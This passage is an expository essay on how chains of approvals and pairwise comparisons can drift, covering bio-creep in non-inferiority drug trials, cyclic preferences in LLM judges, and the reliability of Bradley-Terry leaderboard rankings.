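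The developer's stopping point could be a minimum test score of 85 that stays fixed from one release to the next. In the worst case above, scores fall from 90 to 88, 86 and then 84, so the overseer would reject the third release even though it scored only 2 points below the second. A minimum of 84 or 86 might have been just as reasonable, and either would also have stopped the slide to 70.

### Drug trials and bio-creep

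The best-studied real example of this drift comes from medicine. When an effective drug for a serious disease exists, researchers usually can't ethically give patients a placebo instead, so they compare a new drug with the existing one in a non-inferiority trial. This tests whether the new drug is worse by no more than a set margin. A small loss of benefit can be acceptable because the new drug may be easier to take or have fewer side effects. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how the benefit can decline over time if a slightly inferior drug becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. Researchers call this bio-creep.

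The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, has an example that shows how fast a benefit could disappear. A drug beats placebo by an estimated 13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 16. Using the cautious figure of 10, a new drug allowed to be at most 4 points worse would preserve at least 60 percent of the benefit. But if each later drug could be another 4 points worse than its predecessor, the third new drug could be 2 points worse than placebo. If each drug instead had to preserve 60 percent of its predecessor's benefit, the guaranteed benefit would shrink from 10 points to 6, 3.6 and 2.2. It would never reach zero, but it could soon be too small to matter to patients.

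Regulators try to limit such losses when they set margins. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, the US Food and Drug Administration considers two margins, one that typically preserves at least half of the existing drug's effect and one set at the largest clinically acceptable loss, and applies the narrower. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, calls bio-creep a recognised regulatory concern in fields with many competing drugs and recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns that bio-creep can also affect medical devices when researchers test new heart stents and valves only against the previous generation.

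A non-inferiority trial requires the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie above the permitted loss, which is a stricter standard than failing to find a difference. With a permitted loss of 2 points, a release of the billing agent that is truly 2 points worse would pass only 2.5 percent of the time, compared with half the time if the overseer checked only that the measured loss was no more than 2. The stricter rule needs more data. On the 1,000-task test, a release would have to score at least 0.6 points higher than its predecessor to pass. To give a release as good as its predecessor an 80 percent chance of passing, the developer would need about 3,500 tasks per version.

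Even a strict rule can fail if the trial is careless. The European Medicines Agency points out that poor trials can make two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. Similarly, if an inattentive overseer marks a fifth of all tasks at random, a true gap of 2.5 points appears as 2 points on average.

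### When bio-creep occurs

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of drug trials to estimate how often creep would occur. Each chain began with a trial of an effective drug against placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. Patients on placebo suffered the event under study, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. To win approval, a new drug had to show that it preserved at least half the effect of its comparator, which was usually the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. They ran 1,000 chains for each combination of settings and counted those in which an ineffective drug was approved, meaning one for which the placebo rate was no more than 1.1 times the drug's.

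When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, creep was rare. In a setting where the new drugs were slightly weaker than the first on average, an ineffective drug was approved in 0.6 percent of chains and a harmful one in none. The comparator's true effect tended to rise and fall rather than steadily decline.

Creep became more common when the comparator's effect changed between trials. Everson-Stewart and Emerson modelled this by letting the drugs work in only some patients and varying that share. In one version the share varied at random. In another it fell from 95 percent in the first trial to 45 percent in the last, as might happen if patients who respond to existing drugs stop volunteering. The table gives the share of chains that approved at least one ineffective drug. It covers the setting that had the most creep under all three conditions, where the new drugs were on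 average much weaker than the first drug. A trial with more events, such as deaths, gives more precise results.

| Effect of a given drug across trials | 100 events per trial | 500 events per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varies at random | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Declines steadily | 16.3% | 10.2% |

Larger trials removed most of the creep when the effect was constant, but much less of it when the effect declined. This is because the analysis estimates each new drug's effect relative to placebo by adding its measured difference from the comparator to the comparator's earlier estimated effect. If drug effects are constant, errors in these estimates are mostly random, and larger trials shrink them. But if the comparator now works less well than it did in its own trial, the old estimate is too high, and more patients in the new trial won't correct it.

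Tracking uncertainty also limits creep. The variances of the links add up, so later estimates become less certain and approval requires stronger results. With 100 events per trial, each comparison has a standard error of about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale used in the simulation. After five links the standard error is 0.45, larger than the first drug's true effect of 0.41. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's effect, up to 48 percent of chains led to approval of an ineffective drug and up to 36 percent to approval of a harmful one.

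An overestimate in the first trial also makes every later drug look better than it is. In one setting with declining effects, the first drug's estimated effect averaged 0.66 in chains that later approved an ineffective drug and 0.55 in the others. The first ineffective drug typically won approval in the ninth of the eleven trials. Choosing the comparator that gave an ineffective drug the best chance of approval made little difference.

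In most simulations, the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed when the comparator changed. In others, it was set slightly below the current comparator's, so it fell as the comparator got worse. Combined with a steady decline in drug effects, this link to the comparator raised the share of chains with an ineffective drug from zero to 23 percent in a setting where new drugs varied little. When new drugs varied widely, the link reduced creep because some candidates were much better than the comparator and became the new comparator.

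This last simulation resembles AI development when a developer makes each release by modifying the previous one. If the changes tend to reduce quality slightly, each candidate starts from an already reduced level. The comparator's performance can also change in AI development. The old billing agent may have scored 90 on last year's tasks but do worse now that the shop sells subscriptions, so adding a new release's measured gain to the old score would overstate the release's quality. The drug simulations show how these conditions can affect a chain of approvals, but not how often AI developers rely on such a chain.

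### Drift without measurement error

Chained price indexes can drift even when every price is recorded correctly. Statisticians often build these indexes by multiplying month-to-month price changes, which makes it easier to add new products. Suppose apples and bread both cost $1, and the index averages the two price ratios each month. If apples fall to 50 cents, the first average is (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. When apples return to $1, the next is (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5. The chained index is then 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, a 12.5 percent rise, although both prices are back where they started. After four such sales it would be up 60 percent, while a direct comparison with the first month would show no change. Using the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ratios) removes the drift in this example. But an index that weights products by sales can still drift, because shoppers who stock up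 during a sale buy less when it ends, so the price fall and the later rise receive different weights.

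## Cycles in pairwise preferences

Drift can build up from losses too small to notice. Even an overseer who sees a clear difference in every comparison can have preferences that don't fit any ranking. The simplest example is a three-item cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Three comparisons among three items have eight possible outcomes. Six fit a ranking and two are cycles, one in each direction, so an overseer who flips a coin each time produces a cycle in 25 percent of triples. Researchers mostly count three-item cycles because, if the overseer has compared every pair, any longer cycle contains one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

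### Where cycles come from

Random error produces cycles among items of similar quality. Suppose the overseer prefers A to B 55 percent of the time, B to C 55 percent, and A to C 60 percent. These rates are consistent with a single quality scale, yet one judgment per pair gives a cycle 24 percent of the time, almost as often as coin flips would. With a majority vote over 101 independent judgments per pair, the rate falls to about 4 percent, and with 1,001 it is practically zero. Cycles are also rarer when the items differ more in quality. If the win rates are 90, 90 and 99 percent, single judgments produce a cycle only 2 percent of the time.

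Position bias can produce cycles that persist when the comparisons are repeated in the same order. Suppose an LLM judge always picks the answer presented first, and the developer presents the pairs as A then B, B then C, and C then A. The judge picks A, B and C in turn, which is a cycle. If the developer presents the third pair as A then C instead, the judge produces the ranking A, B, C, which also reflects only the presentation order. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results turns all three comparisons into ties.

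Some biases never cause cycles. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks all answers on a single scale, length. A judge whose preferences contain no cycles can therefore still be inaccurate.

Cycles can even arise when every judgment is correct. Suppose three attempts at the billing task have these scores out of 10, and the overseer prefers whichever attempt is better on most criteria:

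| | Correctness | Readability | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Attempt B | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |
| Attempt C | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |

A beats B on correctness and speed, B beats C on correctness and readability, and C beats A on readability and speed. The scores contain no error, so more data won't remove this cycle. It occurs because the majority rule ignores the size of each difference. C beats A because it scores one point higher on both readability and speed, even though it scores five points lower on correctness. An overseer who adds the scores always gets a ranking, which in this case is A, B, C.

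Cycles also arise when a developer pools judges who disagree. If we replace the three criteria with three judges who each have a consistent ranking, the majority again prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox. If three judges rank three items independently and at random, their majority forms a cycle 5.6 percent of the time. Adding more such judges raises the figure to almost 9 percent. Asking the same judges again does not remove the cycle if their opinions are stable.

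### How often LLM judges produce cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions. Each judge compared pairs of answers from other language models, seeing each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four results. The first rates in the table below come from four sets of three models, some close in quality and others far apart.

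*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of 30 news articles. The table gives its results for coherence, one of four criteria. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on answers to questions that need a detailed explanation.

| Judge | Study | Triples that form a cycle | Coin-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
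| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 0.25% to 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 0.25% to 2.0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gupta and Kumar | 0.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gupta and Kumar | 1.4% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Gupta and Kumar | 2.2% | 25% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Gupta and Kumar | 4.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% | probably 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% | probably 50% |
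| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% | probably 50% |

The last three rates look much higher than the others, probably because Jahan and colleagues count differently. In their illustration, a triple is excluded from the test if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, since no cycle is then possible. If they excluded every triple whose first two results rule out a cycle, coin flips would give a rate of 50 percent. If the comparisons also came in random order, their rates would correspond to roughly 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 percent of all triples. All of these judges are therefore far more consistent than coin flips. The newest of them date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for later models.

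The GPT-4-Turbo judge produced the fewest cycles (0.25 percent) when the three models differed widely in quality and the most (2.9 percent) when all three were similar, as one would expect from noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern, and its low cycle rate isn't a sign of good judgment. For over 96 percent of instructions, at least one of its three preferences depended on which answer came first. After averaging over both orders, most of its preferences were close to 50 percent. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as one toward longer answers, then determined the winner and prevented cycles.

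For GPT-4-Turbo, too, cycles were closely tied to position. Among the three similar models, its preferences were the same in both orders for 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of the 23 cycles occurred in those 217. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the cycles, because judgments between answers of nearly equal quality are both more easily swayed by order and more prone to noise. But compared with using a random order for each pair, switching positions reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies, including those that involve ties, by 17 to 44 percent. The reduction was smallest for the three similar models.

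Changing the prompt was less effective. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing, the number of instructions unaffected by order rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. A checklist of criteria left the number of cycles at 23. Reasoning may lead the model to consider more criteria, which may then conflict.

An average rate can also hide a few very inconsistent cases. Eight summaries of one article form 56 triples, so even Llama's rate of 0.8 percent means about one cycle for every two articles, and a third of the articles had at least one. Mistral's cycles were more concentrated. Only half of the articles had at least one, compared with about 90 percent if the cycles had been spread evenly. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. Coin-flipping would give 14 on average, and the maximum for eight items is 20. The judge's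 comparisons for that article therefore contained little or no usable ranking.

### Inconsistencies that involve ties

Published rates can be much higher when they include ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared answers in both orders, recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, and counted the sets of five answers with at least one inconsistency. The rate was 15 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, 24 percent for GPT-4o, and 55 percent for the small Llama-3.2-3B. The 25 percent benchmark for a single triple doesn't apply, because five answers contain ten triples. Coin-flipping without ties would produce a cycle in 88 percent of such sets.

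Most of the inconsistencies in Wang and colleagues' tests were sets in which A ties with B and B with C, but A and C don't tie. This is the same intransitive indifference that Luce's coffee drinker shows, and it needn't be an error. Their remedy breaks most ties. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gives probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie each time. The method adds each outcome's probabilities across the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. This reduced the inconsistency rate for Llama-3.1-70B from 15.2 to 4.4 percent.

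### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Many benchmarks reduce the number of comparisons by testing every model against one fixed baseline, such as GPT-4-Turbo in AlpacaEval. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, any baseline gives the same order, because a model with a higher score has a higher win rate against every opponent. If preferences are cyclic, the order can depend on the baseline. Among the three billing attempts, C ranks above B when A is the baseline, A ranks above C when B is the baseline, and B ranks above A when C is the baseline.

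Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings, using each of 20 models in turn as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20 percent of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61 percent of models kept their rank between any two rankings. Sampling noise probably explains some of these changes. Over 805 instructions, a win rate near one half has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so closely matched models could easily swap places.

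The average win rates of the 20 models contained no cycles in any of the 1,140 triples. A cycle did appear when each comparison used only one judgment, in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over both orders and repeated calls removed this cycle.

Milder inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons against each other, so they should do equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68 percent of those comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo won 72 percent. Differences like this can change a ranking without forming a cycle.

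The researchers' solution is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and combines the results with a Bradley-Terry fit. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so with four judge calls for each pair and instruction, the tournament takes about 612,000 calls, compared with about 61,000 for a fixed baseline.

Xu and colleagues also propose a cheaper version called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking), which adds models to the ranking one at a time:

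1. The new model plays a randomly chosen model that already has a rank, on all instructions.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the new model a provisional score.
3. The new model plays the opponent with the closest score that it hasn't yet met, and the fit updates the scores.
4. The third step repeats until the new model has played about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already in the ranking.

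With SWIM, adding a model to a ranking of 20 means comparing it with five opponents instead of all 20. Building the whole ranking takes 65 pairings, or about 209,000 calls. In tests, SWIM agreed with human preferences almost as well as the full tournament did.

The round-robin tournament improved accuracy modestly. Xu and colleagues compared their rankings with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. Their correlation figures imply that the fixed-baseline ranking put 155 of the 190 pairs in the same order as the leaderboard, and the round-robin ranking 160. Correcting the fixed-baseline ranking for the judge's bias toward long answers raised its total to 173, and adding the round-robin tournament to that correction raised it to 177. On this benchmark, the length bias distorted the ranking more than the choice of baseline did.

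### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Counting cycles ignores how strong each preference is. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed a method that uses the margin of each comparison, such as a difference in scores or the log-odds of a win. This method, the Hodge decomposition, splits the margins into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in cycles.

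Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. On a consistent scale A would beat C by 4. To measure the inconsistency, we add the margins on the way round the triangle from A to B to C and back to A. The last step counts as -1 because C loses to A, so the sum is 2 + 2 - 1 = 3. A consistent triangle would give zero. Spreading the 3 evenly over the three comparisons gives a cycle of strength 1, and subtracting it leaves the consistent part:

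| Comparison | Observed margin | Consistent part | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 2 | -1 |

The consistent part corresponds to scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and -1 for C. No other set of scores fits the observed margins with a smaller sum of squared errors. The squared margins sum to 6 in the consistent part and 3 in the cycle, which add up to the observed total of 9, so the cycle accounts for a third of the total. A count of cycles would not include this triangle, because A still beats C.

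If C instead beats A by 1, the margins around the triangle sum to 5. The cycle then accounts for 93 percent of the total, and the consistent part shrinks to margins of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The method still ranks A first, but on weak evidence. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. For GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in the previous example, the remainder is under 1 percent of the total when the margins are log-odds.

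With more items, the remainder splits into local cycles, which show up in triangles, and long cycles, which don't. Suppose an overseer compares six releases only in a ring, where A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and so on until F beats A by 1. Each comparison looks reasonable and there are no triangles to check, but the margins around the ring add up to 6 instead of 0. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the comparisons support no ranking. Jiang and colleagues give an example that does contain triangles, all of them consistent, but also has an inconsistent loop of six items.

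If the cycles are mostly local, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be unreliable while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is sound. Long cycles cast doubt on comparisons between distant items too. They can exist only when the overseer has left some pairs uncompared, because if every pair has been compared and the margins around every triangle add up to zero, all the margins fit a single ranking.

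### Improvements that lead back to the start

Cycles are a particular problem when a developer uses comparisons to choose each new release. Suppose attempt A is the current billing program, and the overseer approves any replacement that is better on most criteria. C beats A and replaces it, then B replaces C, and then A replaces B. After three approvals the developer is running the original program again, and thirty approvals would repeat the cycle ten times.

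The releases can also get worse. Suppose the program scores 80 out of 100 on correctness, readability and speed, and each new release gains one point on two criteria and loses four on the third:

| Release | Correctness | Readability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| First | 81 | 81 | 76 |
| Second | 82 | 77 | 77 |
| Third | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Each release beats its predecessor on two of the three criteria, but the third release is worse than the original on all three. If the pattern continues, every score will be 60 after 30 releases. Unlike drift caused by unnoticed losses, this decline doesn't depend on any failure of measurement. More precise scores would not stop it, but comparing releases by their total score would, because the total falls by two points with every release.

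### Are cycles mistakes?

Some researchers treat cycles as defects in the judge. There is good evidence that many are, since cycles are most common among items of similar quality and become rarer with averaging. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the reliability of each judge in a panel from the comparisons alone. Across eight judges, estimated reliability had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human scores on a set of news summaries. The judges with fewer cycles thus tended to be more accurate, which further supports treating many cycles as defects. However, the method does not detect a bias that most judges share and apply consistently, because their results contain few cycles and the model rates them as reliable.

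Removing cycles does little for accuracy. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of answers in which a judge's preferences lead from every answer to every other and back, counting ties as preferences in both directions. In the judgments of Qwen2.5-Max, 68 percent of answers belonged to such a group, which is a much looser measure than the share of triples that form a cycle. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the comparisons that contradicted the ranking, then trained smaller judges on the remaining data, about 80 percent of the total. Judges trained on all the data had 64 percent of answers in such groups, compared with 50 percent for judges trained on the filtered data, but agreement with human majorities rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

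The other repairs had similar results. *TrustJudge* reduced inconsistencies in Llama-3.1-70B's judgments by more than two-thirds, while the share of comparisons that matched the human-checked answer rose from 80.4 to 81.6 percent. Gupta and Kumar removed all cycles by reversing as few comparisons as possible. The new ranking of the eight systems agreed with the human ranking on one more pair out of 28 for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two. Mistral's ranking agreed on only 15 of the 28 pairs, hardly better than chance, although just 4.1 percent of its triples were cycles.

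These gains are small partly because a cycle shows an inconsistency but not which comparison is wrong. Reversing any one of the three results removes the cycle, but two of the three possible repairs may reverse a correct judgment. Repairing cycles also doesn't fix errors that don't create one.

Jiang and colleagues argue the opposite, that cycles may be "an inherent characteristic of the data". A group that decides by majority can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent, and so can one person who weighs several criteria. Cycles also occur in games, where one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Xu and colleagues took the idea of a tournament from research on such games, where a result against a single opponent is a poor measure of skill. They also note that human preferences may be intransitive, which would limit how closely any single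 ranking can match them.

A preference model can represent cycles if it gives each item more than one number. For example, it can give item A a score s and a position (x, y) on a plane, and set the log-odds that A beats B at

sA - sB + (xA yB - yA xB)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry model, and the bracketed term can produce cycles. Suppose three items have equal scores and are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The bracketed term is 0.87 for A over B, B over C, and C over A, so each of these preferences holds in 70 percent of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three items the same score and predict 50 percent for every pair, however much data it was fitted to.

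A model with these extra numbers needs more comparisons, and with too few it will fit noise as a cycle. It also doesn't always identify a best item. In this example, each item loses to one of the others 70 percent of the time. Choosing one of the three at random wins half the time against each of them, but that is little help to a developer who has to release one program.

The case for allowing cycles is weak so far when ranking whole language models, since Xu and colleagues found none among their 20 models after averaging. It is stronger for single answers that trade one quality against another. A developer can test whether a cycle is noise by repeating the comparisons in both orders. If the cycle persists, it reflects how the judge weighs the items, but not necessarily their quality. The majority rule in the billing example produces a stable cycle, yet a shop that cares most about charging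 the right price has no reason to replace attempt A with attempt C.

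## Rankings built from chains of comparisons

Even an overseer whose preferences contain no cycles rarely compares every pair. On a large leaderboard, nobody may have compared the newest model with one that dropped out two years ago. The Bradley-Terry model still gives both a score, but the gap between the scores depends on chains of comparisons through other models. The shape of the comparison graph determines how much small errors add up along those chains.

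### Inferring a gap that nobody measured

The Bradley-Terry model predicts how A would do against C by adding the log-odds that A beats B to the log-odds that B beats C. Fang and colleagues point out that methods that simply count wins don't use such indirect comparisons. A model that has faced only weak opponents can therefore look stronger than it is.

Bradley-Terry assumes that log-odds add along a chain, and this assumption matters more in longer chains. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, an older alternative, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller both predict that A would beat C 78 percent of the time. But suppose eleven models are ranked in a chain in which each beats the next 60 percent of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that the weakest would beat the strongest 1.7 percent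 of the time, and Thurstone-Mosteller predicts 0.6 percent. Both fit all ten links exactly, so no amount of data on those links can show which prediction is right.

The fit also requires that, however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) restates this condition from 1957. A new model that has won all its comparisons fails the condition, and its fitted score is infinite.

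An overall ranking requires a connected comparison graph, and leaderboards can lose links when they retire old models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, simulated the effect. The Bradley-Terry ranking closely matched the models' true skill when the comparison graph was dense, but it put several models in the wrong order when the graph was sparse or disconnected.

### Comparison graphs as electrical circuits

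One comparison between two models gives p(1 - p) units of information about the gap between them in log-odds, where p is the probability that the first model wins. For evenly matched models this is 1/4, so m comparisons estimate the gap with a variance of about 4/m. If we treat each compared pair as a resistor with resistance 4/m, the rules for electrical circuits give the variance for any pair of models, including pairs that were not compared directly.

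If the overseer compares A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, each link has a resistance of 0.04. Resistances in series add up, so the gap between A and C has a variance of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.28. If the overseer also compares A with C directly 100 times, the two routes are in parallel, and the reciprocals of their resistances add up. These are 12.5 for the route through B and 25 for the direct link, so the variance falls to 1/37.5, or 0.027, and the standard error to 0.16.

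The effective resistance between two models is the resistance of the single resistor that could replace the whole network between them. With enough data, it equals the variance of the fitted gap. Chen shows that this variance is close to the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased method can achieve with the same comparisons. Rayleigh's monotonicity law, another law of circuits, implies that adding comparisons never increases this variance for any pair.

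Comparisons between unequal models carry less information. If one model wins 99 percent of the time, p(1 - p) is about 0.01, and the overseer needs 25 times as many comparisons as for an even match for the same precision. If a third model lies halfway between the two, splitting the comparisons between the two links gives a smaller error than comparing the two models directly, but only when the stronger model wins more than about 96 percent of the time.

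### Eleven models and 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer has released eleven versions of the billing agent, all about equally good, and can run 1,000 comparisons. Leaderboards usually report such results on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

If the overseer compares each version only with the next, there are ten links with 100 comparisons each. Each link has a variance of 0.04, and these add up to 0.4 across the chain. The standard error of the gap between the first and last versions is therefore 0.63 log-odds, or 110 Elo.

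If the overseer spreads the 1,000 comparisons over all 55 pairs, each pair gets only about 18, and the direct comparisons of the first and last versions give a standard error of 81 Elo. But those two versions are also linked indirectly through each of the nine others, and together these indirect routes provide more than four times as much information as the direct comparisons. Combining the direct and indirect comparisons gives a variance of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2 log-odds, or 35 Elo, which is as precise as 100 direct comparisons of the two.

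Now suppose the overseer has a constant bias of 0.05 log-odds towards the later version in each pair, perhaps because newer versions write in a more fashionable style. If the two versions are equally good, the later one will win 51.2 percent of the time. With 100 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so nobody would notice the bias in a single link. Over ten links, it adds up to 0.5 log-odds, or 87 Elo.

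In the full design, each version's score is its average margin against all eleven versions, counting its margin against itself as zero. The last version gains 0.05 against each of the ten others, which raises its score by 0.5/11, or 0.045, and the first version loses the same amount. The gap between them is therefore wrong by 0.09 log-odds, or 16 Elo. This error stays below 0.1 log-odds however many versions there are, while the error in the chain grows by 0.05 with every link.

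The overseer could also choose a design between these two, either by adding a direct comparison between the first and last versions, which turns the chain into a ring, or by comparing every version with the first. The table shows the errors for all four designs in Elo.

| Design | Comparisons per link | Standard error, first to last | Largest standard error for any pair | Bias, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
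| Chain | 100 | 110 | 110 | 87 |
| Ring | 91 | 35 | 60 | 16 |
| Every version against the first | 100 | 35 | 49 | 9 |
| All 55 pairs | 18 | 35 | 35 | 16 |

Adding a single link therefore improves the estimate of the gap between the first and last versions as much as comparing all the pairs does. Comparing all the pairs gives better estimates of the other gaps. Comparing every version with the first also works well here, although with cyclic preferences the ranking would depend on that choice of baseline.

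More data reduces only the random error. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the gap between the ends falls to 35 Elo in the chain and 11 in the full design, but the biases remain 87 and 16.

The full design removes most of this bias because the bias doesn't fit a single scale. The overseer's bias towards the last version is 0.05 whether that version is compared with the first or the tenth, but the biases on the links from first to last add up to 0.5. None of the designs removes a bias that does fit a single scale. Suppose the overseer prefers longer answers and each version writes slightly longer ones, so that the bias is 0.05 between neighbours and 0.5 between the first and last. All four designs then give an error of 87 Elo.

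Comparing every pair takes a lot of work when there are many versions, and it may not be necessary. Chen studied items arranged in a line, where the overseer compares each item only with those at most r places away. When r is at least about the square root of the number of items, and each link has enough comparisons, estimating the gap between the two ends is nearly as easy as estimating the gap between neighbours. With 100 versions, this means comparing each one with the ten before it. A constant bias towards the later version would still build up, but six or seven times more slowly than in a simple chain.

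### An error bound for any comparison graph

Earlier guarantees for Bradley-Terry rankings mostly assumed that the comparison graph was fairly even, for example that every pair had the same chance of a comparison. Real graphs are not like this. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved a bound without that requirement. For n items, with high probability, the error in the fitted gap between every pair i and j is at most a constant times

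√(Rij log n) + (log n)²/λ

Here Rij is the effective resistance between the two items. The spectral gap, λ, measures how well connected the whole graph is and is small when only a few comparisons join two large groups. In the eleven-version example, λ is about 8 for the chain and 200 for the full design. The bound requires the true scores to stay within a fixed range and λ to grow faster than (log n)² as items are added.

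The first term is the random error for that pair. The second is bias from the fitting itself. Log-odds are a curved function of win rates, so random errors in the win rates don't cancel exactly after conversion, and the fitted gap can be biased even if the judge is unbiased. Han and colleagues give an example with 2,048 items in which two items are each compared with all the others but never with each other. One wins two-thirds of its comparisons and the other wins one-third. With 100 comparisons per link, the random error in the gap between the two has a standard deviation of 0.0066 log-odds, while the fit overstates the gap by 0.0075. This bias is only about 1 Elo, but it shrinks only with more comparisons per link, not with more items.

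This lean can make confidence intervals misleading. In a simulation with 8,192 items, Han and colleagues gave 20 of them many more opponents. The average error in the gaps among those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039 log-odds, but the intervals became so narrow that the small lean made them miss the true gap too often, and the nominal 95 percent intervals contained it well under 95 percent of the time.

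Han and colleagues also examined a real comparison graph of 124,005 professional tennis matches from 1980 to 2024. Only 11 percent of the possible pairs among its 1,076 players ever met. Even so, the graph connects players from different eras well enough that the standard error of the gap in strength is between 0.15 and 0.45 log-odds (26 to 78 Elo) for 90 percent of pairs. For the worst-connected pair it is 111 Elo, about the same as between the ends of the eleven-version chain. These figures assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, including its assumption that a player's strength never changes.

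### Removing two votes

Small errors matter most when the top models have nearly equal scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Since they couldn't test every set, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. As a check, they also deleted 1 percent of votes at random, 100 times for each dataset.

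| Dataset | Removals that changed the top model | Share of votes | Top model unchanged after random 1% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77% of trials |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100% |
| WebDev Arena (web programming) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 100% |

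The two votes that reversed the order of two versions of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena were both upsets, in which a user preferred a much weaker model to one of these versions. Upsets have a large influence because a vote moves the fitted score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If the predicted chance of a win is 95 percent, a loss moves the score 19 times as far as a win does.

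Even so, two upsets can change the order only when the scores are almost equal. Suppose each of two models has 5,000 votes, each carrying 0.2 units of information. Deleting two upset losses raises a model's score by about 0.002 log-odds, or a third of an Elo point, while the standard error of the gap is about 8 Elo. If those deletions can swap the two models, the gap that ranks them is therefore far smaller than its standard error. It would take about 480,000 direct comparisons to make a true gap of 1 Elo twice its standard error.

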